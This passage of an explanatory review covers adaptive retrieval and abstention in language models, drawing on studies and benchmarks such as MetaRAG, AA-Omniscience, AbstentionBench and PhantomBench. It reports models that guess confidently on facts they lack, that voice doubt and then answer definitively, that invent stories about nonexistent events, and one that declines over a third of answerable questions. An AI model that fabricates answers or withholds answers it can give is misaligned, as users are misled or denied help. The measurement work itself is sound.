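Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, describe the decision with three probabilities. Let p be the chance that a model answers correctly from memory, r the chance that a search returns a passage containing the answer, and g the chance that the model answers correctly once it has such a passage. They assume that the model always fails when the passage lacks the answer, so searching produces a right answer with probability r × g. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, also subtract a cost for searching. Combining the two, a model should search if

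r × g − p > c

where c is the cost of a search, measured in right answers. If c is 0.05, twenty searches cost as much as one right answer is worth. Some invented figures show how the rule works:

| Question | p | r | g | Gain, r × g − p | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.09 | No |
| Date of the Teton Dam's collapse | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.42 | Yes |
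| Founding date of a village, which hardly any page gives | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.03 | No |

The model almost certainly can't recall when the village was founded, but a search would probably fail too. A model therefore can't decide whether to search based only on whether its memory will fail.

### Popularity as a guide

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the PopQA benchmark to find out when searching helps. It has 14,000 questions based on 16 kinds of Wikidata statement, such as who directed a film, and includes the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model got 15 per cent right from memory, and a version of GPT-3 got 19 per cent. A 2.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on these questions when given one retrieved Wikipedia passage.

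Over all the questions, a passage raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34 to 41 per cent, but it also spoiled many right answers:

| From memory | With a passage | Share of questions (%) | Passage contained the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24 | 83 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 17 | 88 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49 | 11 |

From these figures, r is 0.42 and g is 0.84. When the passage lacked the answer, GPT-3 got 10 per cent of the questions right with the passage and 22 per cent right from memory. Chen and colleagues' assumption that the model always fails when given such a passage is therefore only slightly too pessimistic.

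Searching helped most with unpopular subjects and could hurt accuracy on popular ones, so Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each kind of question and searched only when the subject fell below it. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects. This version reached 46.5 per cent accuracy, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the threshold, because searching was better for them on nearly every question.

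An entity's popularity is a rough guide to how much a model can recall about it, because the model may recall some facts about an obscure entity and not others. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, found that models can retain common kinds of fact even about less common entities. Their system therefore chooses between search and recall based on how common both the entity and the kind of fact are.

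### Other signs of a gap

Page views measure how famous a subject is, not what a particular model has stored. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead treat low token probability as a sign of missing knowledge. Their method, FLARE, has the model draft its next sentence without searching. If any token's probability falls below a threshold, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

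The draft also supplies the search query, which is risky if the draft is wrong. Joe Biden attended the University of Delaware, but a model that wrote that he attended the University of Pennsylvania might retrieve pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes the doubtful words from the query or has another model turn them into a question. It can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, such as those Tan and colleagues found in every sample. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that FLARE and a similar method, DRAGIN, can start a search only after the uncertainty appears in the model's output.

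*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to produce special tokens. Some trigger a search, and others mark whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model has written. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), a separate critic model inserts these tokens into the training set of more than 150,000 examples. The model therefore learns to search where the critic placed search tokens, which may not be where its own memory fails.

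In *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024), a small classifier estimates how complex a question is. The system then answers simple questions without searching, searches once for moderate ones and searches several times for complex ones. But a simple question can be obscure, and the classifier would have to detect the unfamiliar name to identify the question about David Hibbett's bachelor's degree as one that needs a search. Chen and colleagues also object that a classifier's labels may not match what a different model can answer.

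*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning and lets the model learn for itself what signals a gap in its knowledge. While reasoning, the model can write a search query, read the results and continue. Training rewards correct final answers, so the model learns to search in situations where searching has tended to produce them. This improved results over baselines with retrieval by an average of 41 per cent for one model and 20 per cent for another. However, because the reward depends only on the answer, it does little to discourage needless searches.

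### Searches between steps of reasoning

Some questions require several facts, and a model may be able to recall only some of them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a question about who directed the film that won Best Picture in the year that the Berlin Wall fell. Their system, REALM-Retrieve, pauses a reasoning model after each step, which averages 127 tokens, and computes an uncertainty score:

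score = 0.40 × stated uncertainty + 0.35 × entity uncertainty + 0.25 × disagreement

The system measures stated uncertainty by asking the model how confident it is in its current conclusion. Entity uncertainty is high when the document collection has little or ambiguous information about the names in the step. The system measures disagreement by sampling three alternative continuations and comparing them. A small separate network then uses the score, the reasoning so far and any earlier searches to decide whether to search. Its training reward is the quality of the final answer minus penalties for the number of searches and the delay they cause.

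In the Berlin Wall example, the model recalled the year without searching, then searched once to check the film and once to find its director. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each combine two to four facts. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Method | F1 | Searches per question | Seconds per question |
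|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 | 12.4 |
| One search at the start | 59.4 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| Searches at fixed intervals | 65.4 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

The timing of the searches mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the uncertainty score with random numbers, the system searched just as often, but F1 fell to 62.7. The advantage over Search-R1 was smaller on two other question sets, HotpotQA (2.6 points) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2.3 points).

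Removing entity uncertainty from the score lowered performance by 2.1 points, and Guo and colleagues report that entity uncertainty helped especially with rare entities. However, it can be high because the collection contains little information about a name, which is also when searching that collection is least likely to succeed.

### Comparing confidence with action

In *MetaRAG*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two mistakes a model can make when searching. Over-searching means continuing to search when the model already has enough information to answer. In one case, a model's first search identified the right actor, Toby Kebbell, but the model searched again and answered with something else. Under-searching means answering before the model has enough information. In one case, a model found the name of a band's guitarist, Vivian Campbell, but not his nationality, and answered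 with the band's nationality.

Their method trains a model to act on its own estimate of whether it can answer. Before each decision in training, they ask the model whether it can answer the question confidently, and subtract the probability of "No" from that of "Yes". The model should answer if the result is positive and search if it is negative. A right final answer gets a reward of 1 + 0.1s, where s is the share of decisions that follow this rule, and a wrong one gets nothing. For example, a right answer after three decisions, two of which followed the rule, gets about 1.07. Before each decision, the system also randomly proposes either searching or answering, and the model has to check whether the proposal is appropriate.

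Qi and colleagues trained models on two sets of questions and tested them on seven, including PopQA. For Qwen2.5 7B, the results were:

| Training | Right, all seven sets (%) | Searches per question | Right, PopQA (%) | Searches per question, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 39.6 | 2.61 | 42.7 | 1.90 |
| HiPRAG | 42.9 | 2.17 | 45.8 | 1.88 |
| GiGPO | 43.9 | 1.25 | 48.1 | 1.14 |
| MetaRAG | 45.4 | 1.74 | 48.5 | 1.85 |

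HiPRAG uses another language model to identify over-searching and under-searching, and GiGPO gives separate credit to individual steps. The comparison with GiGPO is the most reliable, because Qi and colleagues ran it themselves but took the other two methods' results from another paper. On PopQA, MetaRAG gained only 0.4 points over GiGPO with 62 per cent more searches. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 3.1 points over GiGPO with 9 per cent more searches.

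The part of the reward that compares confidence with action mainly reduced the number of searches. Adding it cut the smaller model's searches from 2.14 to 1.60 per question, while the share of all questions it got right barely changed, from 41.9 to 41.7 per cent. MetaRAG's smaller model still often searched too little. An outside language model judged that it had answered too early on 30.1 per cent of the test questions, compared with 35.6 per cent for GiGPO's smaller model.

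### Searching after an uncertain answer

Chen and colleagues' method requires no training. The model first answers from memory, and the system searches only if the average negative logarithm of the answer's token probabilities exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.001 is very strict because the system then skips the search only if the geometric mean of those probabilities is at least 99.9 per cent.

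They also improved the search itself. The model writes a short passage about the question, the system searches with both the question and this passage, and it keeps the results that fit both. The table gives the average share of exactly right answers on five sets of questions:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: right (%) | Searched (%) | Qwen2.5 72B: right (%) | Searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 22.8 | 0 | 31.9 | 0 |
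| Always search, ordinary method | 35.8 | 100 | 38.8 | 100 |
| Always search, improved method | 37.8 | 100 | 39.8 | 100 |
| Improved method, threshold 0.001 | 37.9 | 92.4 | 40.3 | 83.5 |
| Improved method, threshold 0.01 | 37.8 | 83.9 | 40.3 | 70.5 |

For the smaller model, nearly all the gain over ordinary searching came from finding better passages. The larger model gained half a point from the threshold and could skip almost 30 per cent of its searches. It gained most on TriviaQA, where it got 67.2 per cent right when it searched for about half the questions and 64.6 per cent when it searched for all of them.

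Asking the models whether they needed to search worked much worse. The 7-billion-parameter model chose to search on only 0.1 per cent of the questions, although it could answer fewer than a quarter of them from memory. The 72-billion-parameter model chose to search on 51 per cent, but it was slightly less accurate than with ordinary searches on every question.

### When the search finds nothing useful

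Searching is least reliable for the rarest entities, because few pages cover them. Mallen and colleagues found that when GPT-3 was given a retrieved passage and still answered wrongly, the passage lacked the answer 88 per cent of the time. They also found that a search method that compares meanings did better on PopQA as a whole, while one that matches words did better on the least popular entities.

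Guo and colleagues examined 847 questions that their system got wrong. In 43 per cent, the document collection didn't contain the information needed. Another 26 per cent involved poor search queries, often because a name was ambiguous, such as "Washington" for a person or a state. In the remaining 31 per cent, the search interrupted the model while it was still exploring approaches. Their Berlin Wall example is also ambiguous, since *Driving Miss Daisy* won Best Picture for 1989, but the award presented in 1989 went to *Rain Man*.

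A model is much more useful if it can recognise a failed search. In the earlier Teton Dam example, the model has an 80 per cent chance of finding a passage with the date and a 90 per cent chance of then answering correctly. If it always answers, it is right 72 per cent of the time and wrong 28 per cent. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, the model loses an average of 0.12 points, so it would do better to abstain without searching. If it abstains whenever the passage lacks the date, it is wrong only 8 per cent of the time and gains an average of 0.48 points.

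Searching seems to make models less likely to abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about future events, some rested on a false premise, and some were too vague, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. An obscure question is much like these unanswerable ones if no available page gives the answer.

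The retrieved passages strongly affected whether models abstained on unanswerable questions. In tests of six models, each abstained on at least 89 per cent of these questions when all the relevant evidence indicated that there was no answer. When all of it seemed to support an answer, none abstained on more than 20 per cent. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the passages the searches returned indicated that there was no answer, because pages seldom mention what nobody knows. For example, an article about a village with no known founding date will usually not mention the founding date at all.

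Telling the six models that they could abstain raised their abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2 to 60.2 per cent and lowered their accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4 to 69.9 per cent. Training might achieve more, but it would need a suitable reward. MetaRAG's reward is zero for both a wrong answer and an admission that the search found nothing, so it encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do.

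### The case for always searching

A developer could have the model search for every question, so that it never has to decide when to search. This is sensible for small models, which gain from searching on most questions and judge poorly when they need to. It also gives users a source to check, which is especially useful when they have never heard of the subject.

Looking something up adds proportionally less delay when the model already writes a long answer. For Guo and colleagues' reasoning model, one search at the start added 0.8 seconds to an answer that already took 12.4 seconds. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, adding a passage nearly doubled the response time of a 6-billion-parameter model that gave short answers.

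Xie and colleagues estimated costs from typical prices, counting each search as 500 generated tokens and each token the model reads as a quarter of a generated token. With search available, the cost per correct response rose almost fivefold for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 16 per cent for a large Qwen reasoning model. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on answerable questions stopped rising once the search limit reached about seven, while its costs kept growing.

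Most of the possible savings from skipping searches come from questions about well-known subjects. Compared with always searching, Mallen and colleagues' popularity threshold halved the cost of using GPT-3 on PopQA, but saved only 15 per cent on EntityQuestions, which has few popular subjects.

Searching the web also reduces privacy, because it sends part of a user's request to the search engine's operator. A query about an obscure person can reveal more about the user than one about a celebrity, since fewer people have a reason to ask. A developer can avoid this by searching a private copy of Wikipedia, but Wikipedia covers far fewer rare entities than the web. Neither Xie and colleagues' cost formula nor Guo and colleagues' reward includes privacy, so a developer who cares about it would have to set c higher.

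## How well current models recognise their gaps

Most of the experiments on abstention used open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how the largest current models handle facts they lack. In its test, AA-Omniscience, models get obscure questions without a search tool and can decline to answer.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

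The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them so that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. One question is about the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

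A second model grades each reply. For the question about coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. The two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model breaks even by answering when it has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. It is therefore different from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

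The original questions were hard for the models of the time. Of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested, only three scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Later results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scoreboard include much higher scores on the same questions. Some of the figures below follow from the published ones by arithmetic:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partial or not attempted (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
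|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49 | 33 |

GPT-5.5 recalled far more than GPT-5 but was no more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. Its net score rose because there were fewer questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by abstaining more often. Gemini 3 Pro answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly and about 40 per cent wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave roughly half as many wrong answers, and its share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. Abstention training could have produced that change, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

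### Scores in December 2026

Version 1.1 of the test appeared in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Removing easy questions lowers a model's accuracy and net score, but has little direct effect on its hallucination rate, because that rate excludes questions the model answers correctly.

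In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its Max setting, led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scoreboard with the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. It failed to get 21 per cent right, and its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was therefore 12/21, or about 57 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51 to 63 per cent.

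At High, the lower setting, Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 77 per cent and a net score of 64, which also gives a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. The higher setting seems to have added right answers without changing how often the model guessed at the rest.

Fable 5.2's scores are labelled "Default Fallback", so they may partly reflect a different model. The earlier Claude Fable 5 sent 9 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions to Claude Opus 4.8 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it.

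Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High) had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent each. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the original questions was 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The change of questions is very unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Carbon was outside the top three for net score, and the third-placed entry scored 64. At Carbon's hallucination rate of 4 per cent, a model would need an accuracy of about 66 per cent to beat that score, so Carbon's accuracy was probably no more than 66 per cent. Fable 5.2's accuracy was therefore at least 13 percentage points higher, though Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers.

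Which of the two is more useful depends on how serious an error is. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to 43. Carbon would beat that with an accuracy of only 50 per cent.

### Low rates from models that know little

LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 per cent. On a late scoreboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with a rate of 1 per cent. Models this small can store few obscure facts, so they must be unable to answer most of the questions. They evidently decline nearly all of those, so a model can abstain when it should even if it stores few facts.

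A low rate doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions, however. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero. Suppose three models could each answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly if they tried:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Withholds half of what it knows | 20 | 3 | 77 | 4 | 17 |
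| Answers nearly everything it knows | 38 | 6 | 56 | 10 | 32 |

The third model is the most useful of these but has the highest hallucination rate. The net score ranks them sensibly, but Jackson and colleagues point out a weakness: a model that refused every question would have come fourth among their 36, because nearly all the others scored below zero. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

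The company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately instead of the net score. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that refused every question would get the full 5 points, about half of the 10 that Fable 5.2 earns from the two measures together.

AA-Omniscience tests each model on each question only once, so its scores can't show whether Carbon has stored fewer of these facts than Fable 5.2 or declines more of the questions it could answer. To measure how many right answers a model loses by abstaining, a tester could ask it each question twice, once with abstention allowed and once without, and count the questions it gets right only when it has to answer.

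### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to reason makes it worse at noticing when it can't answer. The researchers tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no proper answer as posed. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern something nobody knows, or are about events after the model's training. The researchers also took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

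Developers made the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 from two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. On average, the reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24 per cent less often than the chat models. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable problems. In some cases the models invented the missing information.

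Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

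Tülu 3, an open series of models, offers a clue to the cause because it includes a published version from after each stage of training. Training on example answers and on human preferences generally increased abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary details. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this clear-cut reward affects how a model handles uncertain questions. That fits the argument that scoring without a penalty for errors encourages guessing.

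The evidence has limits. A small Llama model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human ones for only 88 per cent of a sample. The models tested are also old, and the strongest include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Noticing that a question omits a dog's weight is also a different skill from recognising that one doesn't know a fact. Fable 5.2's nearly constant hallucination rate at different settings suggests that more thinking need not make a current model guess more, but it doesn't show how reasoning training affected the model.

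Model size made almost no difference to abstention within the Llama family, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, and led to few unnecessary abstentions.

### Invented names

A tester who asks about something that doesn't exist can be sure that no model has stored it. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names for nonexistent things by recombining parts of real names, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and fragments of the names of historical events into "Battle for Wagner". They kept a name only if it never appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6 per cent of the names in a sample might exist, but removing those didn't change the findings.

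They asked 23 models about the names in several ways. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed to abstain, for a subset of invented events, works and places:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
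| gpt-oss-20B (medium) | 4 | 58 | 38 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 32 | 38 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |

Most models did best when asked directly whether the thing existed. When the question presupposed that it existed, gpt-oss-20B gave a location for 68 per cent of things it would mostly have recognised as doubtful if asked directly. Users who ask about an obscure place usually assume it exists. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model tested, did worse than 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions and about the same on the fourth. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got much worse at 32 billion.

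Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models fail more often, but they compare models from different families, so reasoning training may not be the cause. With gpt-oss-20B, raising the reasoning level from low to medium reduced failures. That result counts only replies that reached a final answer, and many replies at the medium level ran out of tokens before reaching one.

Llama 3.1 8B's low figures partly reflect a general tendency to abstain, because it also abstained relatively often on common, real things. Abstaining replies can also be inaccurate. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found false or invented claims in 11. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that it knew of no such event, then added a made-up story about a derailment near Atlanta's airport.

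They also tested whether these results carry over to rare things that do exist. They counted a real concept as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, the abstention rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare ones and at 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. For a typical model, 9 per cent of abstentions on invented concepts would have to be reclassified, say from "expresses uncertainty" to "asks for context", to match the mix of abstention types for rare ones. Matching the mix for common ones would take 43 per cent.

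A model that abstains on invented names probably tends to abstain on rare real ones too. But the correlation between the two abstention rates would be just as high if every model abstained half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones. It also doesn't show whether a model declines the rare questions it can't answer, because Jung and Gonen recorded only whether it abstained. A model that abstained on every unfamiliar name would do very well on PhantomBench, even if it had stored useful facts about many of them.

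### Invented and real questions together

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, put both kinds of question in one test. It has 960 questions with known answers, from public sets such as TriviaQA, and 240 that nobody can answer, such as which artist painted a mural for the invented Alderport civic hall. They tested nine open models with up to 24 billion parameters, of which the newest was Qwen3.5-9B. Results for four of them, on the 1,080 questions kept for testing, were:

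| Model | Answerable: right (%) | Answerable: wrong (%) | Answerable: abstained (%) | Unanswerable: abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 46 | 6 | 92 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 52 | 4 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 30 | 36 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 58 | 0 | 11 |

Qwen3-8B declined to answer all of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones.

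The wording of the prompt had a large effect on some models. A shorter version of the same instructions raised Llama 3 8B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 11 to 73 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on the answerable ones by about four percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B's overall score hardly changed with the shorter prompt, but fell by seven points with a third version that put markers around each part. A model can therefore look much better or worse at recognising its gaps depending on the prompt.

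Public test questions may also be contaminated, meaning that a model saw them and their answers in training. Meng and colleagues rated each answerable question's contamination risk as low, medium or high, based on features such as its wording and the prominence of its subject. When they matched high-risk questions with low-risk ones by topic, format and difficulty group, they found only ten questions on each side, and Mistral was 10 percentage points less accurate on the high-risk ones. When they matched by difficulty group alone, Mistral was 42 points more accurate on the high-risk questions. The test therefore can't establish whether contamination raised the scores.

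Keeping questions private is a better safeguard. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions. When version 1.1 came out, the net scores of 86 models averaged just 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If developers later train on the public questions, models should score higher on those than on the private ones.

A simple classifier that looked only at sequences of letters and words could tell the unanswerable questions in Know2Guess from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98, using clues such as the words "observatory", "composer" and "festival". A model could therefore abstain on many of the unanswerable questions because of their wording, without checking anything it has stored.

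Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral were good at declining questions about things that don't exist but poor at declining real questions that they couldn't answer. Qwen abstained on 92 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but on the answerable ones it gave 399 wrong answers and abstained only 49 times. By AA-Omniscience's definition, its hallucination rate on the answerable questions was 89 per cent, and Mistral's was 94. The prompt's wording partly explains this. It allowed abstention only if the answer was unknown or could not be determined from the question, which doesn't clearly cover a fact that one particular model lacks. Some of the questions were also multiple-choice, which makes a guess more reasonable.
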